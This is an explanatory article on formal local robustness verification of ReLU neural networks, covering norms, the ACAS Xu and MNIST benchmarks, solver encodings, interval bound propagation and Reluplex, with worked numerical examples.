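# Local robustness verification of neural networks: the property, the solvers and the cost

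## What does local robustness verification ask?

Local robustness verification is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove or disprove statements about hardware and software. It applies to trained neural networks that sort inputs into categories. Given one input and a small distance, a verifier determines whether the network gives a different label to any other input within that distance. It returns either such an input or a proof that none exists among the infinitely many inputs in the neighbourhood. The subject took shape in the 2010s, when researchers found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make accurate image classifiers commit obvious mistakes. At about the same time, engineers were beginning to consider such networks for cars and aircraft.

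### From an input to a label

A classifier of this kind consists of layers of nodes. The first layer holds the input, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings. Each node in the next layer multiplies every value from the layer before by a fixed weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total z through an activation function. Most work on verification concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). A ReLU is active if z is positive and returns z unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and returns 0.

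The last layer has one node per label, and the value at each node is that label's score. The network assigns the label with the highest score. The margin is the expected label's score minus a rival label's score, so it is positive exactly when the expected label scores higher than the rival. A verifier treats the trained weights and biases as fixed.

A small example network has two inputs, two ReLUs and two labels, A and B. The ReLUs compute h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1). Label A's score is 1 + h2, and label B's is h1. For the input (0.3, 0.1), the first ReLU is active, with h1 = 0.4, and the second is inactive, with h2 = 0, because 0.1 − 0.3 is negative. A scores 1 and B scores 0.4, so the network predicts A with a margin of 0.6.

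### Robustness at a point

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies, made by slightly changing one it classifies correctly. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 39 verification methods, credits the discovery of adversarial examples to Szegedy and colleagues. It credits the first systematic method for making them to Goodfellow and colleagues, who used the derivative of the network's error with respect to the input to choose the direction of the change. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) points out that an adversarial example for one network often works on another, so an attacker can succeed without seeing the target network's weights.

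The property that rules such examples out around one input has a short definition. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network N δ-locally robust at an input x0 if

for every x: ‖x − x0‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x0).

Here N(x) is the label the network gives to x, the double bars stand for a distance, and δ (ε in many papers) is the radius, the largest allowed distance from x0. Only x varies in local robustness, whereas global robustness and individual fairness both compare two unknown inputs.

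The right-hand side refers to the network's own answer at x0, not the true label. A network that reads a handwritten 7 as a 1 can therefore be robust around that image, and a network that answers 1 to every input is robust everywhere. Local robustness is a kind of stability, and it is evidence of correctness only where the network's label at x0 is already known to be right.

The definition also does not specify how to measure distance, and three measures are the most common. For example, the change from (0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.5) adds 0.3 to the first number and 0.4 to the second.

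- The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L∞ distance is the largest single change: 0.4.

The L∞ distance never exceeds the L2 distance, and the L2 distance never exceeds the L1 distance. A fixed radius δ therefore allows the most inputs under L∞ and the fewest under L1, so a proof of robustness under L∞ also holds for L2 and L1 at the same radius.

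Whether the toy network is locally robust at x0 depends on the choice of norm. At (0.6, 0.5) the label flips from A to B, because A still scores 1 but B scores 1.1. B can match A only if h1 ≥ 1 + h2. Since h2 is never negative, this requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1. The sum at x0 is 0.4, so the changes to x1 and x2 must add at least 0.6 in total. Every flip is therefore at an L1 distance of at least 0.6, an L2 distance of at least 0.6/√2 (about 0.42), and an L∞ distance of at least 0.3. The input (0.6, 0.4), where the scores tie, is at exactly these minimum distances. With δ = 0.4, the network is thus locally robust at x0 under L1 and L2 but not under L∞. This argument is a complete verification. Testing individual points, however many, could not have proved robustness under L1 or L2. On a real network, the same reasoning has to cover hundreds or thousands of ReLUs, whose states may change from one part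 of the region to another.

### Two early test cases

Much of the early evidence comes from a family of small networks for aircraft and from a collection of handwritten digits.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing in the 2010s. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the first verifier to handle the ACAS Xu neural networks, describes how they were developed. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so the developers tried neural networks as a compressed replacement. Seven quantities describe an encounter. The developers discretized two of them, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, and trained one network for each combination of values. The resulting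 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and outputs five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The network chooses the advisory with the *lowest* score, so comparisons of scores are reversed from those for a network that chooses the highest. Earlier certification work tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider that insufficient for a network, because its inputs are continuous and a faulty region can lie between the simulated encounters.

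MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 pixels (784 inputs) with one of ten labels. Each research group trains its own network on these images, so a result "on MNIST" means little unless the reader knows which network it is about.

Under L∞, the neighbourhood of x0 is a box in which each input can move up or down by at most δ, independently of the others. With 5 inputs the box has 32 corners, and with 784 it has about 10^236. Even checking every corner would not be enough, because ReLUs make the scores nonlinear and the worst point may lie elsewhere in the box.

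With so many inputs, the three distances can also differ greatly. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel of a digit shifts by 0.01. The L∞ distance is 0.01, the L2 distance 0.28 and the L1 distance 7.84. If a single pixel changes by 0.28 instead, all three distances are 0.28. The two changes are therefore equally large in L2, but the single-pixel change is 28 times larger in L∞. Meng and colleagues report that L∞ is widely used for robustness verification, partly because it matches the way the attack of Goodfellow and colleagues limits its changes. Another, practical reason is that linear constraints and ReLUs can express L1 and L∞ exactly, but not L2.

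Both test cases are still in use. The report on the field's annual contest, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), lists the 45 ACAS Xu networks and several MNIST classifiers among the benchmarks.

### Bounding the scores instead of the label

Someone has to choose x0 and δ, and a radius that is reasonable for one input can be unreasonable for another. Deep inside a region where every sensible answer is "strong left", the network's label should stay the same even under large changes to the input. Near the line between "strong left" and "weak left", the label has to change somewhere, so a flip under a tiny change is not a fault, even though the property requires an identical label there too.

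Katz and colleagues therefore proposed a variant. A network is (δ, ε)-locally robust at x0 if

for every x: ‖x − x0‖ ≤ δ ⇒ for every label ℓ: |score of ℓ at x − score of ℓ at x0| < ε.

Here ε is a second number, the largest tolerated change in a score. The label may change, provided that no score jumps.

In the toy network, label A leads by 1 to 0.98 at (0.52, 0.46), and raising both inputs by 0.01 produces a tie. The network therefore fails the first definition with L∞ at this input for any δ of 0.01 or more. But within an L∞ distance of 0.2, neither score changes by more than 0.4, and the same bound holds around (0.3, 0.1), where the margin is wider. The network therefore passes the second definition at both inputs with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, without tuning the radius for each.

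A network can satisfy the second definition even though its label changes, as it does around (0.52, 0.46). Satisfying the definition guarantees that the label stays the same only when the expected label's score at x0 exceeds every other score by at least 2ε. The expected label's score then falls by less than ε and any other score rises by less than ε, so the expected label still has the highest score. Anyone using this definition also has to decide how large a change in score matters, and scores have no natural unit.

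Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs on one ACAS Xu network, with δ fixed at 0.018. Two failed for ε = 0.01, one failed for ε = 0.02, and all five passed for ε = 0.03. They considered their variant better than the original, but later work has mostly used the original. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2026) defines local robustness as the label staying unchanged and measures distance in L∞. The 2025 competition likewise treats a prediction of any other class as a violation of robustness.

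### Attacks, verifiers and their answers

An attack tests a network with little computation by searching for an input close to x0 that the network labels differently. Finding the closest such input is computationally hard, so attacks approximate, usually by following gradients. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error and moves the result back into the allowed region if it falls outside. A successful attack shows that the network is not robust near x0, since anyone can run the network on the input and see the wrong label. Gopinath and colleagues stress that a failed attack does not guarantee that no such input exists.

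Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2025 competition, consists entirely of false properties, with counterexamples planted where projected gradient descent has trouble finding them. A tool that reports any of these properties as proven very probably has a bug. SobolBox, a tool entered in the same competition, spreads sample points evenly over the region, refines the extremes it finds, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its own description correctly calls that verdict high-confidence but unsound.

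A verifier has to cover the whole region. By convention, it receives the property in negated form, which describes a violation as an x within δ of x0 that has a different label from x0. The names of its answers come from logic.

- **SAT**, for satisfiable, means that such an x exists. The property is false, and the solver hands over x as a counterexample.
- **UNSAT** means that no such x exists, so the property holds.
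- **Timeout** means that the clock ran out first.
- **Unknown** means that the method finished, but its estimates were too loose to decide.

Newcomers often misread SAT and UNSAT, because SAT sounds like a good result but means that a counterexample exists, while UNSAT means that the network is robust at the radius tested. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check one ACAS Xu input at five L∞ radii. The results were SAT at 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and UNSAT at 0.025 and 0.01, so the largest radius at which the network is robust for that input lies between 0.025 and 0.05. Another input gave UNSAT at all five radii.

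A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it decides every query when given enough time. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, so the usefulness of a sound but incomplete verifier depends on how often it returns a definite answer. An attack that returned "robust" whenever it failed to find a counterexample would be unsound, however good its search was.

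Meng and colleagues describe a trade-off between soundness, completeness and reasonable running time, in which designers usually give up one of the three. Early tools kept the first two and let the running time grow, while many later ones gave up completeness to handle larger networks. De Palma and Urban observe that modern verifiers routinely impose time limits on large networks, so even tools that are complete in theory return inconclusive answers in practice.

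The competition's scoring suggests that the field considers a wrong verdict much worse than no verdict. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150. When two tools disagree, Kaulen and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that claims a violation, because the organisers can easily check its counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output scores. An UNSAT verdict has no single input that they could check in this way.

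## How does the property become a query for a solver?

A solver takes a list of constraints on some variables and either finds one set of values that satisfies them all or proves that no such values exist. The verifier therefore receives the property in negated form, so that the constraints describe a violation.

### From "for every" to "is there one"

Running the network once on x0 gives the expected label, which the query treats as a constant, along with x0 and δ. The property covers every x within δ of x0, so the solver searches for a counterexample, meaning one such x at which another label scores at least as high as the expected label. Only x is unknown, so the query needs one copy of the network, whereas queries for global robustness and individual fairness need two.

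The words "at least as high" make a tie count as a violation. This matches the definition in Katz and colleagues, where a network assigns a label to an input only if that label's score is strictly higher than all the others. It is also conservative, because UNSAT then means that the expected label scores strictly higher than every other label everywhere in the region.

Robustness is one case of a more general query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a pair of regions, one of inputs and one of undesired outputs. The solver determines whether any input in the first region produces an output in the second. For robustness, the input region is the neighbourhood of x0, and the undesired outputs are those in which a rival class scores at least as high as the class assigned to x0. Katz and colleagues used the same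 form, with different regions, to check that ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead.

### Writing the network as constraints

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two labels, A and B:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- score of A = h1
- score of B = h2 + 0.05

At x0 = (0.6, 0.2), h1 is 0.4 and h2 is 0, because 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 is negative. A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.05, so the expected label is A and the margin is 0.35.

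The L∞ neighbourhood is the easiest part to encode, since it is just a lower and an upper bound on each input. An L1 neighbourhood needs an extra variable for each input, at least as large as the change in that input in either direction, and a constraint that these variables add up to at most δ.

The weighted sums inside the network are linear equations, which solvers accept as they stand, but the ReLUs are not linear. Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU in Reluplex by a pair of variables, one for its value before the activation function and one for its value after. Here z stands for the value before and h for the value after. The equations of the preceding layer determine z, the next layer uses h, and the constraint h = max(0, z) connects the two. With δ = 0.16, the complete query for the example is to find values that satisfy all of the following:

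- 0.44 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.76 and 0.04 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.36
- z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x1 + x2 − 1
- h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2)
- h2 + 0.05 ≥ h1

The last line is the violation: B scores at least as high as A.

Reluplex accepts the max constraints directly. General-purpose solvers need a substitute, and Katz and colleagues had to supply one when they compared Reluplex with such tools. For solvers that combine logic with arithmetic, they wrote each ReLU as an if-then-else expression. For Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, they used variables that can only be 0 or 1. Their encoding has one such variable for each state, and it shortens to a single variable b, with b = 1 for active, and a very large constant M:

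−M(1 − b) ≤ h − z ≤ M(1 − b), 0 ≤ h ≤ M·b, z ≤ M·b.

If b is 1, the first constraint forces h to equal z, and the others only keep h from being negative. If b is 0, the last two constraints force h to 0 and z to 0 or below, and the first has no effect because M is so large. Every constraint is now linear, but the solver still has to choose one of two states for each ReLU.

Engineers seldom write these constraints by hand. Most tools read the trained network from one file, in a format called ONNX, and the property from another, in a format called VNN-LIB. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, X0 and X1 stand for the first two inputs and Y0 and Y1 for the first two outputs, so the property file for the example needs three lines:

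```
(assert (and (<= 0.44 X0) (<= X0 0.76)))
(assert (and (<= 0.04 X1) (<= X1 0.36)))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The verifier builds the constraints for the ReLUs from the network file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the designers separated the two files so that a tool can verify the file engineers deploy instead of a translation of it. They also list faults in version 1.0, including the lack of a formal syntax and the incompatible variants that solvers have come to use.

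### One query per rival label

A network with k labels has k − 1 rivals to the expected label, and a violation by any one of them violates the property. A single query can cover them all by joining the k − 1 conditions with "or". Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition required this form for robustness.

The other way is to pose k − 1 targeted queries, each with one rival's inequality. In DeepSafe, Gopinath and colleagues write the query for a rival l′ and an expected label l as

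there is an x in the region with score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l).

An ACAS Xu network has five advisories, so it needs four such queries (with the inequality reversed), and an MNIST classifier needs nine. If all the queries return UNSAT, the network is robust in the region. A single SAT answer refutes robustness, so the remaining queries are unnecessary.

A SAT answer for l′ means that l is not the only label with the highest score at x, which is enough to violate the property. The network may not label x as l′, because a third label may score higher than both. Requiring l′ to have the highest score would make each query more complex, since it would need one inequality for each of the other labels instead of just one.

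Targeted queries can also rule out a particular misclassification when the network fails the combined query. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a network that reads traffic lights. An engineer may need a guarantee that it never mistakes red for green, but accept that it sometimes mistakes green for yellow.

The queries do not depend on one another, so they can run on separate machines. Katz and colleagues tested this on an ACAS Xu network with five machines, using their variant of the property, which limits how far each score may move and so gives one query for each of the five labels. At one input where the property held, the time fell from 1,272 seconds to 277. This is close to the best that five machines can do, because a proof needs all five answers. Where the property failed, the gain varied. One violation took 17 seconds either way, whereas another took 7,548 seconds in sequence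 and 785 in parallel. This more than ninefold gain suggests that the sequential run spent most of its time on other labels before it reached the one with the violation.

The order of the queries therefore matters when they run one at a time. Gopinath and colleagues start with the label that has the second-highest score at the centre of the region and work downwards, because that label is the most likely to outscore the expected one. Reluplex also typically answers SAT queries faster than UNSAT ones.

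### Up to 2^n linear cases

The ReLUs make each query hard. Once the state of a ReLU is known, its constraint becomes linear. An active ReLU gives h = z with z ≥ 0, and an inactive one gives h = 0 with z ≤ 0. If the state of every ReLU is known, the whole query consists of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can then either find a solution or prove that none exists.

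Each ReLU has two states, so a network with n ReLUs has 2^n combinations of states. Every input in the region belongs to at least one combination. The original query is therefore SAT if any combination contains a violation and UNSAT otherwise. The two ReLUs in the example give four combinations, while the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network give about 2 × 10^90, far too many to check one by one.

Katz and colleagues report that solvers which simply enumerate the cases come close to this worst case in practice and can handle only very small networks. They also tried Gurobi on eight simple ACAS Xu queries, with a four-hour limit. It solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, the five that timed out were the ones it could not solve without splitting into cases.

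### Interval bounds

Many of the combinations cannot occur in a small region. Interval bound propagation, which takes little compute, can often rule them out before the search starts. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes this calculation layer by layer.

The calculation begins with the range of each input, expressed as a centre and a half-width. For an L∞ region, these are the input's value at x0 and δ. The centre of a node's weighted sum is the same sum applied to the centres of its inputs. Its half-width is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In the example, both ReLUs have weights of 1 or −1 on two inputs, so both half-widths are 2δ:

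- z1 lies between 0.4 − 2δ and 0.4 + 2δ
- z2 lies between −0.2 − 2δ and −0.2 + 2δ

Applying max(0, ·) to both ends of the range of z gives the range of h. The ranges of h are then the input to the next layer, and the process repeats until it gives ranges for the scores.

A ReLU is active throughout the region if the lower bound on z is positive, and inactive throughout if the upper bound is zero or less. In either case, a linear equation can replace the ReLU without a split. A ReLU is unstable if its lower bound is negative and its upper bound is positive, and only unstable ReLUs need splits. If only 20 of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, at most 2^20 cases, or about a million, would remain.

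In the example, h2 is inactive throughout the region when δ is at most 0.1, and h1 is active when δ is below 0.2. Larger regions leave more ReLUs unstable, which is one reason verification takes longer as the radius grows. For one input Katz and colleagues tested on ACAS Xu, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1.

### The example at three radii

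When δ = 0.05, the bounds put z1 between 0.30 and 0.50, so h1 is active, and z2 between −0.30 and −0.10, so h2 is inactive. A scores at least 0.30 and B scores exactly 0.05, so the margin is at least 0.25 everywhere in the region. The solver can return UNSAT without any search.

At **δ = 0.16**, z1 lies between 0.08 and 0.72, so h1 is still active, but z2 lies between −0.52 and 0.12, so h2 is unstable. A scores at least 0.08 and B at most 0.17, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.08 − 0.17 = −0.09. This negative bound does not prove robustness, but it is not a counterexample either. A scores lowest at (0.44, 0.36) and B scores highest at (0.76, 0.36), so no single input produces both scores. The bound is too low because interval bounds do not account for both ReLUs depending on the same x1 and x2.

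Splitting on h2 restores this connection.

- If h2 is inactive, then x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and B scores 0.05. The margin is x1 − x2 − 0.05. It is smallest at (0.44, 0.36), where it equals 0.03.
- If h2 is active, then x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and B scores x1 + x2 − 0.95. Subtracting this from A's score of x1 − x2 cancels x1 and leaves a margin of 0.95 − 2·x2. Since x2 is at most 0.36, the margin is at least 0.23.

Both minima are positive and the two cases cover the whole region, so the query is UNSAT. The proof took two linear cases instead of four because the bounds had already determined whether h1 is active.

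With **δ = 0.20**, the region now includes (0.4, 0.4). At that point h1 and h2 are both 0, so A scores 0 and B scores 0.05. The query is SAT, with (0.4, 0.4) as the counterexample.

The same formulas give the exact radius at which robustness ends. In the inactive case, the smallest margin is 0.35 − 2δ, which reaches zero at δ = 0.175. In the active case, it is 0.55 − 2δ, which is still 0.20 at that radius. The network is therefore robust at x0 for every δ below 0.175, and at 0.175 the two scores tie at the input (0.425, 0.375). Interval bounds without a split prove robustness only for δ below 0.1375. More elaborate verifiers narrow this gap by bounding each node with linear functions of the inputs.

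### Searching for the largest provable radius

No such formula is available for a real network, and each query covers only one radius. But a counterexample within δ of x0 is also within any larger distance, and a proof for δ also covers every smaller radius. As δ grows, the answer therefore changes from UNSAT to SAT and never changes back. Katz and colleagues note that binary search can find the radius where it changes to any desired precision.

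The search keeps a lower radius with a proof of robustness and an upper radius with a counterexample, and tests the midpoint between them. The midpoint becomes the new lower radius if the solver returns UNSAT and the new upper radius if it returns SAT. In the example, the search starts from 0.05 and 0.20 and proceeds as follows.

| δ tested | Interval bound on the margin | Smallest margin | Answer | New range |
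|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.10 | UNSAT, no split | 0.125 to 0.20 |
| 0.1625 | −0.10 | 0.025 | UNSAT, after a split | 0.1625 to 0.20 |
| 0.18125 | −0.175 | −0.0125 | SAT | 0.1625 to 0.18125 |
| 0.171875 | −0.1375 | 0.00625 | UNSAT, after a split | 0.171875 to 0.18125 |

Every query halves the range, so four queries reduce it from 0.15 to less than 0.01.

If no upper radius is known at the start, the search can first look for one. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) gives a procedure that doubles the radius after each success until an attempt fails, and then bisects. Each attempt has a time limit, so two solvers can follow different sequences of radii for the same input. If an attempt fails because time ran out, the upper radius has no counterexample. The result is then the largest radius that one solver could prove in the time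 allowed, and the network may be robust well beyond it.

Benchmark designers use similar searches to find difficult queries. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a set of image-classification queries called OVAL21, for which the designers ran two binary searches per image. One search found the largest radius at which a popular attack failed to find a counterexample, and the other found the smallest radius at which a bounding method that needs relatively little computation failed to prove robustness. They then chose a radius two thirds of the way from the smaller result to the larger. In the example, interval bounds would give 0.1375 and a perfect attack would give 0.175, so the rule would select 0.1625, where a proof needs a split. A verifier's success rate on such a benchmark therefore measures its performance at radii chosen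 to be hard, and is weak evidence of how often it would succeed at a radius chosen for practical reasons.

The queries in a binary search overlap heavily, yet most verifiers start each one from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues instead record every combination of ReLU states that the solver has proved free of violations. A combination with no violation at one radius has none at any smaller radius, so later queries at smaller radii can skip it. In the example at δ = 0.20, the margin is at least 0.15 wherever h2 is active. A solver that had established this before finding the counterexample could skip the active case at 0.1625 and check only the inactive one. Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to the Marabou verifier and tested it on three tasks, including the search for the largest robust radius. Reusing the saved results made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast.

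## How does Reluplex search for an answer?

Reluplex begins by giving every variable in the query a value. These values usually violate some of the constraints, so the solver changes a few of them at a time until all the constraints hold or it proves that they cannot all hold. The name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Katz and colleagues extended that algorithm to cover ReLUs and built the result into a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT).

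### Satisfiability modulo theories

A satisfiability solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables, combined using "and", "or" and "not", and looks for values that make the formula true. An SMT solver extends this to formulas built from statements in a mathematical theory, such as "x ≥ 3, or x + y ≤ 2" in linear arithmetic.

SMT solvers commonly have two components. A SAT engine treats each arithmetic statement as simply true or false and chooses which ones should be true. A theory solver then checks whether any numbers make all the chosen statements true at once. If no such numbers exist, the SAT engine has to make a different choice.

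An ordinary SMT solver can represent a ReLU as "z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0". The SAT engine then has to choose a case for every ReLU, which brings back the enumeration of up to 2^n cases. Katz and colleagues instead made the ReLU part of the theory, so h = max(0, z) is a single statement, like a linear inequality, that the theory solver handles directly. The SAT engine chooses a case for a ReLU only when the theory solver sends it that ReLU to split on, which is called splitting on demand.

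### The simplex method

Simplex works with linear equations and bounds on the variables. An inequality such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1 becomes the equation b = x1 + x2, where b is a new variable with an upper bound of 1.

The solver arranges the equations in a tableau, so that each has one variable alone on its left-hand side. The variables on the left are called basic, and the others, which appear only on the right, are called non-basic. The solver also stores a lower and an upper bound for every variable (either may be infinite) and the current assignment, which gives each variable a value. All the values start at 0. The assignment always satisfies the equations but may violate some of the bounds.

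The search uses two operations. An *update* changes the value of one non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. A *pivot* swaps the roles of a basic and a non-basic variable. The solver rearranges the basic variable's equation to put the non-basic variable on the left, then substitutes the result into the remaining equations. This rewrites the equations without changing the value of any variable.

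If a non-basic variable is outside its bounds, the solver can bring it back with an update. A basic variable cannot change on its own, because its equation determines its value. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the solver searches the right-hand side of its equation for a variable with slack, meaning one that can move in the direction needed without leaving its own bounds. The solver pivots the two and then updates the variable that was out of bounds. This may push other variables out of bounds, and the solver then corrects those.

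Sometimes no variable on the right has any slack. Suppose b = x1 + x2 has to be at least 3, but x1 and x2 are both at their upper bounds of 1. Then b cannot exceed 2, so the constraints contradict one another and the answer is UNSAT. If all the variables are within their bounds, the answer is SAT and the assignment is a solution. In other applications, simplex usually has a second phase that looks for the best solution by some measure. Reluplex needs only the first phase, since any counterexample refutes robustness.

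### Letting ReLUs be wrong for a while

Simplex lets variables violate their bounds temporarily. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's output h differ from max(0, z) during the search, where z is the ReLU's input. It keeps a list of these (z, h) pairs. At first it works only on the linear constraints. Once all the variables are within their bounds, it looks for pairs that violate h = max(0, z) and repairs them.

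Reluplex keeps the simplex rules for updates, pivots and contradictions. Katz and colleagues added four rules for broken or undecided ReLUs and replaced the success rule with a stricter one. In the rule names, b stands for the backward-facing variable z, and f for the forward-facing variable h.

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | The pair is broken, z is non-basic and h is not negative | Sets z to the value of h |
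| Update_f | The pair is broken and h is non-basic | Sets h to max(0, z) |
| PivotForRelu | A variable of the pair is basic | Pivots it with a non-basic variable from its equation, so that an update becomes possible |
| ReluSplit | The bounds allow z to be negative or positive | Creates two branches, one with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0 |
| ReluSuccess | All variables are within their bounds and no pair is broken | Returns SAT |

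For example, if z is −2 and h is 3, Update_b changes z to 3 and Update_f changes h to 0. Either change makes h equal ReLU(z), but it may push another variable out of bounds. Update_b requires h to be non-negative because a ReLU can't output a negative number for any z.

ReluSplit changes only a bound on z. To make a branch linear in that ReLU, the solver must also enforce the matching equation, h = z or h = 0.

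Reluplex tries repairs first and splits only on ReLUs that stay broken, because a repair takes just a few arithmetic operations, while a split turns one problem into two. Katz and colleagues call this a lazy treatment of the ReLUs and say it let them verify networks ten times larger than anyone had before.

### A small query from start to finish

To show the rules at work, Katz and colleagues use a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

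- z1 = x and h1 = max(0, z1)
- z2 = −x and h2 = max(0, z2)
- y = h1 + h2

The query is whether any input between 0 and 1 produces an output between 0.5 and 1. For inputs in this range, the output equals the input, so any input between 0.5 and 1 works and the answer should be SAT.

To put the equations into a tableau, the solver introduces three extra variables:

- a1 = z1 − x
- a2 = z2 + x
- a3 = y − h1 − h2

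Each extra variable has lower and upper bounds of 0, so the original equations hold in any solution. At the start, the three extra variables are basic and the other six are non-basic. The bounds on x are 0 and 1, those on y are 0.5 and 1, h1 and h2 have a lower bound of 0, and z1 and z2 have no bounds. The table gives the assignment after each step.

| Step | x | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | a1 | a2 | a3 | Still wrong |
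|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a3 is above 0 |
| 2. Pivot a3 with h1, update a3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | h1 ≠ max(0, z1) |
| 3. Update_b on z1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a1 is above 0 |
| 4. Pivot a1 with x, update a1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a2 is above 0 |
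| 5. Pivot a2 with z2, update a2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The only violation at the start is in y, which is non-basic, so the solver uses an update to raise it to 0.5. This also raises a3 to 0.5, because a3 = y − h1 − h2. To lower a3, the solver can increase h1 or h2, but it cannot decrease y, which is at its lower bound. It chooses h1 and pivots, rewriting the equation as h1 = y − h2 − a3. Setting a3 back to 0 then makes h1 equal to 0.5.

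Every variable is now within its bounds, so plain simplex would stop here and return SAT. But the assignment does not describe a real run of the network, because it gives the ReLU an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. Update_b repairs this mismatch by raising the input z1 to 0.5, which pushes a1 out of bounds.

The last two steps make the rest of the network consistent with this repair. Pivoting a1 with x gives x = z1 − a1, so the input becomes 0.5 when a1 returns to 0. The solver substitutes this expression for x into the equation for a2, which becomes a2 = z1 + z2 − a1 and equals 0.5. Pivoting a2 with z2 then returns a2 to 0 and lowers z2 to −0.5. The second ReLU is then inactive, so its output of 0 is correct.

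ReluSuccess now applies, so the solver returns SAT with the input 0.5. Running the network on that input gives an output of 0.5. The search took one ReLU repair and no splits.

### Repairs that go in circles

The example depended on a lucky choice at step 2. If the solver had pivoted a3 with h2 instead of h1, h2 would have become 0.5 while z2 was still 0, and the second ReLU would have been the broken one.

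Suppose the solver repairs it with Update_b. This raises z2 to 0.5, which also raises a2 = z2 + x to 0.5. To bring a2 back to 0, the solver must lower x or z2. It cannot lower x, which is already at its lower bound of 0, so it lowers z2 to 0, and this breaks the same ReLU again. If it keeps choosing Update_b, it repeats these steps forever.

Setting h2 to 0 with Update_f would escape the loop, and so would splitting on the second ReLU. In the branch where that ReLU is active, −x must be at least 0, so x must be 0. The output is then also 0, which is too small, so the branch is UNSAT. In the inactive branch, h2 is 0, so the output has to come from h1, and the search continues as in the table.

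The solver has no general way to tell in advance which repairs will work. Reluplex therefore counts how often it repairs or pivots each ReLU pair and splits on a ReLU when its count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. A lower threshold would produce more branches, while a higher one would make the solver spend more time on repairs that don't work.

### Tighter bounds during the search

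A third way out of the loop is to notice that the second ReLU can never be active. Once z2 is basic, its equation is z2 = a2 − x. Since a2 must be 0 and x lies between 0 and 1, z2 lies between −1 and 0, so h2 is always 0.

Reluplex applies this reasoning to all basic variables. For a variable v with the equation v = c1·v1 + c2·v2 + …, the smallest possible value comes from taking the lower bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the upper bound of every variable with a negative one. The largest possible value comes from the opposite choice, and neither value depends on the current assignment. If either value is tighter than the stored bound for v, Reluplex replaces that bound, which may then help tighten the bounds of other variables.

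This is the same arithmetic as in interval bound propagation, but the tableau lets it run in more directions. Interval propagation goes from the inputs to the scores and doesn't use the query's constraints on the scores. In the example, substituting y ≥ 0.5 and h2 = 0 into the equation h1 = y − h2 − a3 gives h1 ≥ 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output has a positive input, so the first ReLU must be active in any solution. Now that both ReLUs' states are known, the query is linear and simplex can finish it without repairs.

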